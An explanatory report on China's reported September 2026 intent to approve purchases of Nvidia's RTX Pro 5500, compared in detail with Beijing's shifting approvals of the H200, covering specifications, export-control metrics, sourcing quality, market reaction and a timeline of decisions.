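# China's September 2026 signal on Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, compared with its earlier H200 approvals

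## What are the two chips, and whose permission does a sale to China need?

In September 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT, or "the industry ministry") reportedly told some large technology companies that it intended to approve their purchases of a new Nvidia graphics card, the RTX Pro 5500. Beijing had already granted approvals for a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, but only small deliveries had followed by August 2026. How well does a stated intent to approve predict that chips will arrive?

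Nvidia is the American company whose processors train and run many of the world's large AI models. The customers here are the biggest Chinese internet companies: ByteDance, the company behind TikTok; Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud-computing group; and Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat. US export controls limit what Nvidia may sell them, and Beijing has its own curbs because it wants to support Chinese chipmakers, as *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) explains.

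### The hardware

Nvidia designed the H200 for data centres, where four or eight of the chips sit in one server and many servers work on the same job. The RTX Pro 5500 is a card for workstations, the powerful computers that engineers, scientists and film studios use. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*, found an official product page for the card but no press release announcing it.

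Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090* reports that the RTX Pro 5500 uses the same GB202 processor as Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, with 170 of its 192 processing blocks switched on in both cards. The big difference is memory, 84GB against the gaming card's 32GB. Nvidia had used 84GB once before, on the RTX Pro 6000D, a card it sold only in China.

| | H200 | RTX Pro 5500 |
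|---|---|---|
| Generation | Hopper | Blackwell, the next one |
| Memory | 141GB of HBM3e | 84GB of GDDR7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,800GB/s | 1,398GB/s |
| Maximum power | 700W | 600W |
| Reported price in China | no public list price | about $11,400 |
| Intended use | data-centre training and inference | workstations; Chinese buyers want it mainly for inference |

The H200 figures come from NVIDIA's product page and are for the large-server version. Most of the RTX Pro 5500 figures come from TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*, which also cites a US reseller's listing at $17,999. If both prices are right, the Chinese companies would pay over a third less than that listing, though for a very large order.

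The RTX Pro 5500 is the newer design but clearly the weaker chip for AI work, and much of the difference lies in the memory. The H200 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which stacks of memory chips sit right beside the processor and are linked to it by thousands of connections. The RTX Pro 5500 uses GDDR7, a graphics-card memory made up of separate chips on the circuit board, with far fewer connections, each very fast. Bandwidth is the number of connections times the speed of each. The H200 has 6,144 data connections at about 6.25 gigabits a second, which gives 4,800 gigabytes a second. The board maker PNY lists 416 connections for the RTX Pro 5500, which would need to run at about 27 gigabits a second to reach Nvidia's figure of 1,398 gigabytes a second. (Lilly suspects a typing error and thinks the true number may be 448, but the total bandwidth is the same either way.) The H200 therefore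 moves 3.4 times as much data, even though each connection on the RTX Pro 5500 is about four times as fast.

### Training and inference

Training builds an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its output is good. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Three unnamed sources told Reuters that the Chinese companies want the card mainly for inference, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). The card's specifications make this easy to believe.

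A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies 70GB, so it fits on a single chip of either kind. A model of the usual design writes one token (roughly, a piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read all 70GB from memory for each token. For a single conversation, the RTX Pro 5500 can do that at most about 20 times a second, and the H200 about 69 times. Operators get many more tokens from a chip by serving many users together, because one pass through the memory can produce a token for each of them. But every open conversation also takes up memory, and the RTX Pro 5500 has only 14GB left after loading the model, compared with 71GB on the H200, so it can serve fewer users at once. It can still run the model, and because the whole model fits on one card, that card hardly needs to communicate with others. A company short of computing power can therefore buy more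 cards and spread its users across them.

Large training runs are harder to split across chips. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for every parameter, because it stores the corrections and their running averages along with the parameter itself. The same model therefore needs 1,120GB, before counting intermediate results. Holding that much takes at least eight H200s or 14 RTX Pro 5500s, and the chips have to exchange their corrections at each of the run's many thousands of steps.

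That makes the link between chips important. The H200 has NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, which carries 900GB/s. The RTX Pro 5500 plugs into a PCIe 5.0 x16 slot, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2026). NVIDIA's H200 page rates a PCIe connection of that generation at 128GB/s, about a seventh of NVLink's speed. At two bytes per parameter, one set of corrections for the 70-billion model comes to 140GB. At the rated speeds, moving it takes about 0.16 seconds over NVLink and 1.1 seconds over PCIe, and expensive processors may stand idle during that time. A determined buyer could still train on the card. Small models pose no great problem, nor does fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task. A large run would need more chips, more time and probably a lot of engineering to work around the slow link.

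### Total processing performance

US export rules place particular weight on raw computing power, which they measure as total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Bit length is included because a chip can perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a count of operations alone would depend on which format the manufacturer chose to advertise.

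NVIDIA rates the H200 at 3,958 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips certain zeros and so doubles its nominal speed. The US formula counts operations without the shortcut, which halves the figure to 1,979:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figure gives the same answer. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations, half of that is 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 is again 15,832.

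For the RTX Pro 5500 only an estimate is possible, because the launch coverage lists cores, memory and power but no AI throughput. Two sibling cards from the same family offer a way in. PNY's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition* gives that card 24,064 cores and 4,000 "AI TOPS". The unit means trillions of operations a second on 4-bit numbers, with sparsity, as a datasheet from NVIDIA (2026) for the smaller RTX Pro 5000 makes clear. That datasheet lists 14,080 cores and 2,064 AI TOPS. The RTX Pro 5500 has 21,760 cores. Scaling by cores, then halving to remove the sparsity, gives:

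- from the RTX Pro 6000: 4,000 × 21,760 ÷ 24,064 ≈ 3,617; half of that is about 1,808; and 1,808 × 4 ≈ 7,200
- from the RTX Pro 5000: 2,064 × 21,760 ÷ 14,080 ≈ 3,190; half of that is 1,595; and 1,595 × 4 ≈ 6,400

The two results probably differ because the smaller card runs at a lower clock speed. Both could be too high, because Nvidia can limit a card's AI throughput without removing any cores, as it did with the RTX 5090 D, a version of its gaming card for China. Stan calls the RTX Pro 5500 "export-compliant", which may mean that Nvidia has limited this card in a similar way. Whether US rules cover the card depends partly on whether it did.

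By these estimates, the H200 has 2.2 to 2.5 times the computing power of the RTX Pro 5500 and 3.4 times its memory bandwidth. TPP does not include memory, so it probably understates the H200's lead in inference, where a chip spends much of its time waiting for data.

### Two governments

US permission comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls for the Commerce Department. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of its control list. BIS rewrote the entry in October 2023, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and has adjusted it since, including a correction to its licence requirement in February 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Exporters need a licence to send a controlled chip to China, and the application must state the TPP. In the version of the rules on CustomsMobile, a site that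 reprints US trade regulations, that figure is the combined TPP of every chip in the product. A server with eight H200s therefore has a TPP of 8 × 15,832, or 126,656.

According to Stan, US controls bar Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell data-centre chip, from China altogether, while Washington reviews exports of the H200, an older data-centre chip, case by case. A licence allows Nvidia to ship the chips but does not oblige anyone in China to let them in.

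The Chinese side is harder to describe, since Beijing seems to work less through published rules than through private instructions to companies, and outsiders mostly learn of these from unnamed sources. Four bodies matter:

- The industry ministry oversees manufacturing, telecoms and the chip industry. It has the best-documented part in the case of the card. The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026) names it as the body that asked companies to report their purchasing plans, and *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* adds that it wanted to know both how many cards they planned to buy and what for.
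- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the state's economic planner. It steers large investments, including the building of data centres, which gives it a reason to care how much foreign hardware goes into them.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and data security. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, an earlier chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.
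- The customs service controls the border, and it can hold up a shipment that every other office has waved through.

For the RTX Pro 5500, direct reporting supports only the first of these roles. *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* attributes the September signal to the industry ministry alone. It is unclear whether that ministry can speak for the other three bodies, and the signal's significance depends a good deal on whether it can.

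Chips can be delivered to a Chinese company without entering mainland China. Hong Kong is a separate customs territory, so the company can receive them there without their passing through mainland customs. According to the same article, ByteDance and Tencent were told to keep their first H200 shipments in Hong Kong, after the US had cleared the sales.

### From signal to installation

Several separate events lie between an official's encouraging remark and a chip that is processing requests, and different parties control them. This report compares the H200 with the RTX Pro 5500 using seven of these events.

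| Step | Who controls it | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Chinese authorities | Officials tell companies what they intend to allow |
| Approval | Chinese authorities | A company gets permission to buy or import the chip |
| Licence | BIS | The exporter gets US permission, if the chip is a controlled one |
| Order | the buyer | A company asks Nvidia for a definite number of chips |
| Production | Nvidia and its manufacturers | Finished chips exist, and Nvidia sets them aside for that buyer |
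| Delivery | Nvidia, distributors and customs | The buyer receives the chips, in mainland China or in Hong Kong |
| Installation | the buyer | The chips go into working machines |

An approval can also be conditional, meaning it takes effect only if the buyer meets certain terms, and officials may announce it before settling all of those terms. Headlines can therefore make a conditional approval look like the second step when it is closer to the first.

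The events in the table can happen in a different order. Companies can order before they have approval, to secure a place in the queue, and Nvidia can start production before either government has decided. The number of chips can also change from one row to the next. According to Stan, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, while Nvidia warned customers that it could not guarantee to fill the orders, so the order figure is much better evidence of demand than of deliveries.

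Separating these steps makes it clear who held a chip back. If a chip has its US licence but sits in a Hong Kong warehouse because the buyer may not bring it across the border, Beijing is blocking the sale. If the buyer has Beijing's approval but BIS has not issued the licence, Washington is blocking it. If both governments have agreed but the chip hasn't been made yet, the delay is due to Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its processors. The same order can face more than one of these obstacles, so removing one may not get any chips delivered.

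## What did the industry ministry tell companies in September 2026?

The September signal became public on 27 September 2026 through a single story in The Information, an American technology news site. Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* cited two people familiar with the matter, who said the industry ministry had recently asked some companies how many RTX Pro 5500s they planned to buy and what for. They said the ministry had also told some of those companies that it intended to approve the purchases.

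Asking about quantities commits the ministry to very little. Officials could want those numbers to set a quota, or to estimate how much business Chinese chipmakers would lose. The questions amount to a signal only because the ministry also stated its intent, and it is less clear which companies heard that statement. ByteDance and Alibaba were among those asked about quantities, and they probably heard the statement too.

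The wording also varies in strength. In Liu's headline, China "weighs" allowing the purchases, and in the opening sentence it has "signaled it could allow" them, while the ministry's reported message to companies was that it intends to approve them. The reported message is the strongest of the three, because an official who intends to approve a purchase has more or less decided. Such differences are normal when officials give instructions in private, and the cautious reading is that they said something favourable and left themselves room to change their minds.

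### Numbers, prices and dates

Reports gave much more exact details about supply than about permission. ByteDance was reportedly considering buying about 1 million cards at 85,000 to 90,000 yuan each. At about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, that is $12,700 to $13,400 a card, or roughly $13 billion in total.

That price is 11 to 18% above the $11,400 that Reuters' sources gave in October. Tax may explain the difference. China charges 13% value-added tax on most goods, which would raise $11,400 to about $12,900, or 86,000 yuan, within the September range. This explanation works only if the yuan price included tax and the dollar price did not, which is a guess.

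The supply plan was about 500,000 cards a quarter for China, starting in late December. ByteDance's million would use up the first two quarters by itself, leaving Alibaba and everyone else to wait until about the end of June 2027. So the plan was already too small for the demand, even if Beijing approved every request at once. (The start date soon looked optimistic as well: by 20 October, according to Stan, Nvidia was telling customers to expect only early samples in December.)

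Buyers reportedly planned to put eight cards in each server, far more than a workstation normally holds, which suggests they didn't want the cards for ordinary workstation use. Eight cards have 672GB of memory in total, compared with 1,128GB for eight H200s. At one byte per parameter, a server could hold a 600-billion-parameter model and have 72GB left for users' conversations. But the cards would have to exchange intermediate results over the slow PCIe connection, so smaller models would suit these servers better.

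At eight to a server, a million cards would fill 125,000 servers. At up to 600W each, the cards could draw 600 megawatts, not counting the servers' other parts or cooling. A buyer on that scale needs buildings and power connections as well as permission, so even if all the cards were delivered, it could take a while to put them into use.

Companies had until 30 September, three days after the story appeared, to place their orders. The deadline may be why the ministry was asking for quantities when it did. It also meant companies had to decide how many cards to order before they knew whether they could import them. It is unclear how binding the orders were, or whether buyers could cancel if approval never came.

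### What the ministry left open

The morning after Liu's story, 吳 (2026) reported in *中國傳考慮放行輝達新晶片採購 阿里巴巴.字節跳動被要求申報需求* that a company that had declared its demand did not yet have permission to import chips and had not completed a purchase. The timing of any approval, the quantity each company could buy and the approval criteria were still unclear.

Without a date, nobody could tell whether approval would come before the first planned shipments in late December. Without a permitted volume, officials could keep the promise by approving the full million cards for ByteDance or only a tenth of that.

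The approval criteria are perhaps the most troublesome gap in what is known, because the ministry had asked what the cards were for. It could approve them only for engineering and design work, which would be a natural condition for a workstation card. But that would exclude most of what the large buyers wanted, which was to run AI models in eight-card servers. A condition that favoured inference over training would suit those buyers far better. The reported signal is compatible with either condition.

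The ministry also did not publish a document, so customs officers had no list of permitted chips to check a shipment against. Other agencies may not have agreed with the ministry. The Cyberspace Administration told companies in 2025 to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, and nothing in the reported message shows that it had changed its position.

### How good is the sourcing?

The claim about government policy rests on two unnamed people, which is thin evidence but not unusual for this subject. They may well have worked for the companies or for suppliers. If so, they could know exactly what the ministry told the buyers but little about what it decided internally.

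Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips*. Nvidia, Alibaba, ByteDance and the ministry had made no public comment by that Sunday. Outlets in Hong Kong, Taiwan and Pakistan carried the news on Monday, but all relied on Liu's two sources, so their articles don't independently confirm it.

Some secondhand reports made the news sound more definite. The headline of 香港商報's *AI晶片及GPU股下跌 傳内地批准科企採購英偉達先進晶片* (2026) says mainland China has reportedly approved purchases of advanced Nvidia chips, but the article describes only a signal that Beijing might allow them. Reports also differed on US export restrictions. The News International reported that industry executives expected the card to get around them, while 吳 left open how they would affect supply.

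When reporters asked Nvidia about the story, the company neither confirmed nor denied it. Its spokesperson said that "outdated US export controls" and "China's own limits on US imports" were restricting US firms, and complained that the US controls cover gaming products almost five years old. This probably refers to the RTX 4090, a 2022 gaming card that the October 2023 rules kept out of China.

Nvidia has an interest in loosening US controls, and the first half of its statement is a familiar lobbying point. In the second half, Nvidia publicly blamed the Chinese government while its customers were still waiting for that government's permission, which suggests that it did not regard the Chinese limits as a formality. The statement does not indicate how much business each government was blocking or mention the RTX Pro 5500 by name.

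The ministry does not appear to have confirmed or denied the story since. Beijing handles these purchases privately, so the silence is weak evidence either way. In October, Reuters reported large orders, based on its own sources. Those orders give the story some indirect support, because the companies would probably have been less willing to order on that scale without any encouragement from officials.

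### The market on 28 September

Shares in Chinese chip companies fell on the first trading day after The Information's story, but almost everything else fell too, so the story may not be the cause. 马 (2026), in *超4500只个股下跌！创业板指、科创综指均跌超4%*, counted more than 4,500 falling stocks on the mainland exchanges. 香港商報 put the chip companies' fall and the story side by side, and a link is plausible because Chinese GPU designers may lose customers if Beijing lets in more Nvidia hardware.

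The table compares the GPU designers with companies that do not compete with Nvidia's card. The Hong Kong prices are from mid-afternoon and the mainland figures from the close, so small differences mean little.

| Company or index | Business | Fall on 28 September |
|---|---|---|
| Iluvatar CoreX (Hong Kong) | GPUs | 10.3% |
| Biren (Hong Kong) | GPUs | 8.2% |
| GigaDevice (Hong Kong) | mainly memory chips | 6.3% |
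| Innoscience (Hong Kong) | power chips | 4.7% |
| Montage Technology (Hong Kong) | memory-interface chips | 3.7% |
| Innolight, Eoptolink and TFC (mainland) | optical parts for data centres | over 7% each |
| STAR 50 index (mainland) | large technology companies | 4.1% |
| Shanghai Composite index (mainland) | broad market | 1.7% |

The two GPU designers fell furthest among the Hong Kong companies, as one would expect if the news hurt them. But the optical companies lost over 7%, nearly as much as Biren, which is harder to explain this way. They sell parts for data centres, some of them to Nvidia's supply chain, and have no obvious reason to fear more Nvidia sales in China. Iluvatar CoreX was also falling for a second straight trading day, so its decline began before Liu's story came out.

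金融界's *A股收評* (2026) attributed the mainland sell-off to money leaving the market before the National Day holiday, investors selling after good news about US–China relations had arrived, and profit-taking in expensive technology shares. It did not list Nvidia's card as a cause. My best guess from the prices is that the report about the card took a few extra percentage points off the GPU designers' shares, but one day's trading is not enough to confirm this.

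Nvidia's own share price is no more helpful. It rose about 3% in early US trading that day, adding some $167 billion in market value while other chip shares were falling, according to 陈 (2026), in *美股半导体、存储股重挫，ARM跌超8%，SK海力士跌4.48%*. But Nvidia also announced that day that its board had added $150 billion to its share buyback programme, its largest such increase ever, which gave investors a good reason to buy the stock whatever they thought about China.

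### The H200 as a warning

Some of the first coverage cited the H200 as a reason not to expect too much. *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* ends with the fair warning that H200 shipments in August had to stay in Hong Kong.

The same arrangement would be harder to repeat with the new card. One quarter's planned supply of 500,000 cards could draw 300 megawatts, and a crowded city like Hong Kong would probably struggle to find enough space and power for them. Buyers could store the cards there, but couldn't use them to process requests while they were in storage.

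Another version of the warning was that no H200s had arrived by May, despite Beijing's approvals. That was true, but it was four months out of date by the September signal and left out the August deliveries. Those deliveries were small and came after a long wait, and the first chips had to stay outside mainland China. A company planning its computing capacity for 2027 would still want to know that the approvals had led to some deliveries.

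A closer precedent than either came in July 2026, when The Information reported a very similar message about the H200, again from two unnamed people. Officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they "may soon receive permission to buy some H200 chips", according to The Standard's *China plans to let top AI firms buy limited Nvidia H200 chips*. The September message was somewhat firmer, because "intends to approve" is a stronger commitment than "may soon". But the July sources had "direct knowledge" of the matter, which is usually a stronger description than September's "familiar with" it. According to the July report, Beijing would also allow only a limited number of chips. In September the ministry had asked companies how many cards they wanted, but the number it would allow was not reported.

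## What did Beijing approve for the H200, and on what terms?

Beijing changed direction on the H200 at least four times between December 2025 and August 2026. Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, Bloomberg, the Financial Times or The Information. News outlets ran headlines in January and March saying China had approved the chip, but the first sizeable deliveries came only in the summer.

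### From demand surveys to a near-ban

On 8 December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to Chinese customers. The next day, Trivium China (2025), a research firm covering Chinese policy, quoted a Financial Times report that regulators in Beijing were already discussing how to allow limited access to the chip. Buyers would probably have to submit requests and explain why Chinese suppliers could not meet their needs. The regulators had not made a final decision.

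Two days after Trump's announcement, the NDRC and the industry ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and asked how many H200s they wanted. Tom's Hardware's *China holds 'emergency meetings' to discuss Nvidia H200 purchases*, drawing on The Information, describes two limits officials were considering. One would cap a company's Nvidia purchases in proportion to the Chinese chips it had bought or planned to buy. The other would keep the H200 out of sensitive sectors such as finance and energy. Officials would tell companies about any such rules through the usual private instructions, known as "window guidance".

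The industry ministry asked much the same question about the RTX Pro 5500 in September 2026. For the H200, the first sizeable deliveries came about eight months after the question.

Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s in December, at around $27,000 each, according to Reuters' sources. Nvidia told customers it hoped to ship the first 40,000 to 80,000 by mid-February, according to LexisNexis' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February*. At that point, Beijing had not yet approved any purchases.

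The first reports in January seemed to conflict. On 7 January the Irish broadcaster RTÉ carried a Reuters summary of a story in The Information, which said that Beijing had asked some companies to halt their H200 orders and would probably make them buy Chinese chips. The next day Bloomberg reported that China planned to approve some imports as soon as that quarter, for selected commercial uses. Both reports could be true if officials wanted a pause while they wrote the rules.

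China planned to bar the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises from using the H200, according to a Bloomberg article that The Edge Singapore republished in full as *China to approve Nvidia H200 chip purchases as soon as 1Q*. Officials would consider exceptions case by case. It was unclear what "critical infrastructure" would cover. Alibaba rents computing power to state firms and government agencies, so a strict reading could have kept the H200 out of part of its cloud business even after an approval.

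On 13 January, five days after the plan became public, officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the H200 unless necessary. That same week the customs authorities told customs agents, who handle importers' paperwork, that the chip could not enter China. The Standard's *Chinas customs agents told Nvidias H200 chips are not permitted sources say*, which carries Reuters' text, quotes one person briefed on the matter as calling the wording "so severe that it is basically a ban for now". The Information's sources said officials would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) calls the instruction deliberately vague.

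Officials gave no reasons and did not say whether this was a formal ban or a temporary measure. Reuters could not establish whether it covered existing orders. The customs instruction was probably the bigger obstacle because, as reported, it lacked the exception for necessary purchases that buyers had been given. A company that could prove its need might still have had no way to get the chips across the border.

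### The late-January approvals

Ten days later Beijing changed direction again. Bloomberg reported on 23 January that regulators had given Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance "in-principle approval" to move to the next stage of preparing purchases. The companies could now discuss details such as the amounts they needed, according to Advisor Perspectives' *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026). This let them plan orders but was still a statement of intent, which Bloomberg took as a sign that formal approval was close.

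The approval followed on 28 January. Four people told Reuters that China had cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, and that other companies were queuing for later approvals. The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidias H200* reports that every approval came with conditions, which the government was still deciding. Reuters could not find out how many more companies would get approval or what criteria Beijing was using. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, described the three as a first batch and noted that smaller companies with less urgent needs were being drawn towards Chinese suppliers.

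At $27,000 each, 400,000 chips would cost $10.8 billion and cover only about a fifth of the two million on order. Bloomberg reported on 8 January that Alibaba and ByteDance had each privately told Nvidia they were interested in more than 200,000. Those two companies could therefore have taken roughly all of the approved chips, leaving little for Tencent. How Beijing divided the total does not seem to be public.

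One source said that officials granted the approvals while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was visiting China. He arrived in Shanghai on 23 January for annual celebrations with staff, then travelled to Beijing and other cities. But on 29 January, Huang told reporters in Taipei that Nvidia had received no information about the approvals and that he believed China was still finalising its permission. A supplier would normally know about a finished approval worth $10.8 billion, so his answer makes more sense if officials had spoken privately to the buyers but had not yet issued anything that Nvidia could act on.

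On 30 January Reuters added DeepSeek to the list and reported that China's industry and commerce ministries had granted approvals to all four companies, while the NDRC was deciding the conditions (The Standard, *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidias H200 chips*). Only one of the two sources mentioned the NDRC's role, but reports in August also described the NDRC as in charge of individual purchases.

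This division of work matters for the September signal, which came from the industry ministry and only stated an intent. In January the same ministry and a second one approved H200 purchases, but the companies still had to wait for another part of the government to settle the terms.

### The terms under discussion

A fifth Reuters source said in January that the terms were too restrictive and that customers were not yet turning approvals into purchase orders. This is hard to reconcile with two million chips already on order, unless the December orders were closer to reservations. Accounts at the time differed on how binding those orders were. The Information reported that some Chinese server makers had placed non-refundable orders, while Nvidia replied that it does not take payment for chips it hasn't delivered, according to The Decoder.

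The best-documented term is a purchase of Chinese chips, but its form kept changing. In December, officials were considering a cap based on a company's existing and planned purchases. Reuters also reported a proposal to bundle each H200 purchase with a set ratio of domestic chips. By 23 January, Bloomberg's sources said Beijing would "encourage" companies to buy some domestic chips as a condition for approval, but had not set an amount.

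The choice between a cap and a bundle could make a big difference to a buyer. Suppose the ratio were one H200 for every two Chinese chips (an invented figure, since no ratio seems to have become public). A company that already owned 100,000 Chinese chips could buy 50,000 H200s straight away under the cap, but under the bundle it would have to buy another 100,000 Chinese chips to get them. Until Beijing chose a method and a ratio, a company with an approval could not work out what its H200s would cost, so it had good reason not to sign an order. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, an overview by Wang and Delach, two student analysts at Georgetown University, also describes the quota as something Beijing was exploring.

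The other recurring term, and the most consistent part of Beijing's policy on the H200, is that companies must show they need the chip. This condition appeared in the Financial Times report in December, in the "unless necessary" instruction in January, and in the plan that became public in July, which required companies to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs.

A buyer who wants H200s for training can meet such a test fairly easily. Chinese AI companies increasingly use domestic chips for inference, but most still rely on Nvidia's for training, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (Goel, 2026). The same test would be harder to pass with the RTX Pro 5500, which companies want mainly for inference. Buyers would probably have to argue that there are too few Chinese chips, since they could not easily argue that none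 can do the work.

### Another approval in March and a retreat by May

On 17 March Huang told reporters at Nvidia's developer conference in California, "We've been licensed for many customers in China for H200". Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had received purchase orders and was restarting production. Judging by the remark alone, Huang may have meant only US licences. Nvidia had received one in February for small quantities.

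However, a person familiar with the situation told Reuters that Beijing, too, had now given permission for many customers. LexisNexis' *Chinese authorities approve Nvidia's H200 AI chip sales, source says* carries the Reuters account, which calls the January approvals "preliminary", so they seemed to have become final in March. But a source at a Chinese company said in the same article that they did not know whether the government had given final approval, only that Nvidia had said customers could place orders. This is a reason for doubt, because a buyer would normally hear about its own government's decision before its American supplier did. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not aware of the specifics.

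Later statements make it unlikely that Beijing gave final permission in March. In April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the Chinese government had not yet let companies buy the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs*. Lutnick had an interest in blaming Beijing, but Nvidia had less reason to play down its prospects. In May its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country" and had left Chinese H200 sales out of its forecast.

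Beijing may have allowed companies to place orders in March without allowing the chips through customs, or it may have given full permission and then withdrawn it before anything shipped. My guess is the first, because it fits the Chinese company's uncertainty and because no report from the spring mentions officials lifting January's customs instruction.

By mid-May the buyers had pulled back. One source told Reuters that they did so after guidance from Beijing, and partly because of unspecified changes on the US side, according to Aaj News' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*. The date and wording of the guidance are not known, nor is the body that gave it. The industry ministry and the NDRC did not respond to Reuters' questions.

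TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Approves NVIDIA H200 Sales to 10 Chinese Firms* (2026) explains that pressure was also growing within Beijing to block the purchases or review them more strictly. Two recent regulations on supply-chain security from the State Council, China's cabinet, had led officials to look for risky dependence on foreign technology. There is no report that anyone formally revoked the January approvals. The companies may have formally kept the approvals but been told privately not to use them.

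### The July plan and the August permissions

On 8 July, The Information reported the plan for limited H200 purchases and said Beijing "had not yet given" local companies permission to buy the chip. This seems to contradict the approvals reported in January and March. The most likely explanation is that its reporter did not count an approval with unfinished terms as permission, which is reasonable given how little those approvals had achieved.

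The July plan might cover fewer than 200,000 chips, less than half of what the January approvals covered, though officials had not settled the total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Companies had to state how many chips they needed and why. The Straits Times reported that officials had told companies they "will have permission", which is firmer than the "may soon" in The Standard's account of the same story, so September's "intends to approve" may not have been the stronger message.

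July's news, unlike September's, had independent support. A source told the South China Morning Post that the government planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers of the chip (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). The Chinese embassy's spokesperson said only that China's position on US chip exports had been consistent.

The Financial Times reported on 18 August that Beijing had allowed small batches of H200s into mainland China and that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 in recent weeks. A few other companies could soon get similar shipments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing still wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland. Of the three companies named in July, only ByteDance was among the first reported recipients. The July coverage had not named Tencent.

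The NDRC approved these shipments one purchase at a time, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* describes. The week before the Financial Times story, Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker that sells servers containing Nvidia's chips, had told customers that they could order H200 products again. Each order still needed separate NDRC approval, as Goel notes, so customers were not guaranteed to receive the chips.

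Approving chips in small batches lets Beijing slow down or stop at any point without withdrawing a promise. At 10,000 chips per batch, the NDRC would have to grant 20 permissions to reach July's upper figure of 200,000, and 40 to reach January's 400,000.

### What each kind of decision allowed

A useful test of a Chinese decision on the H200 is whether it would allow a customs officer to release a particular shipment. The intent reported on 8 January and 8 July did not meet that test. Companies could estimate their needs and talk to Nvidia, but officials could still drop the plan, and in January they did so within a week.

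The conditional approvals of late January did not pass the test either. They were an advance because they named the companies and set a rough total, and approved companies were presumably ahead of those still in the queue. But the terms were not settled, so buyers could not judge the cost, and the customs instruction from two weeks earlier may still have been in force. A final permission passes the test, but the only clear examples are the NDRC's decisions in the summer, each of which covered a single purchase.

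How firm a decision sounded was also a poor guide to how soon chips would follow. Sizeable deliveries were reported nearly seven months after the January approvals, but about six weeks after the July plan, which sounded weaker.

The table lists the decisions by the date on which they took place or became public.

| Date | Chinese body | Decision | Volume and terms | How it became known | Status |
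|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | NDRC and industry ministry | Asked companies for their demand | Considered a cap tied to domestic chips | The Information | No decision yet |
| 7 January 2026 | Not named | Asked some companies to halt orders | Expected to require domestic purchases | The Information | Informal restriction |
| 8 January | Not named | Planned to approve some imports that quarter | Selected commercial uses; no military or state-owned buyers, with possible exceptions | Bloomberg, unnamed sources | Intent |
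| 13 January | Customs; other officials not named | Barred entry and told companies not to buy | Exception for "necessary" purchases | Reuters and The Information, unnamed sources | Restriction, perhaps temporary |
| 23 January | Not named | Let three companies prepare orders | Domestic purchases expected, amount not set | Bloomberg, unnamed sources | Intent, despite the name "in-principle approval" |
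| 28 January | Industry and commerce ministries | Approved ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | More than 400,000 in total; terms unfinished | Reuters, four sources | Conditional approval |
| 30 January | Same ministries, with the NDRC setting terms | Approved DeepSeek | Volume unknown; terms unfinished | Reuters, two sources | Conditional approval |
| 17 March | Not named | Approved purchases by many companies | Unknown | Reuters, one source | Unclear; probably permission to order only |
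| By 14 May | Not named | Gave guidance that led buyers to pull back | Unknown | Reuters, one source | Informal restriction |
| 8 July | Not named | Planned to let leading AI companies buy | Perhaps under 200,000; buyers must show need | The Information, two sources; South China Morning Post, one source | Intent |
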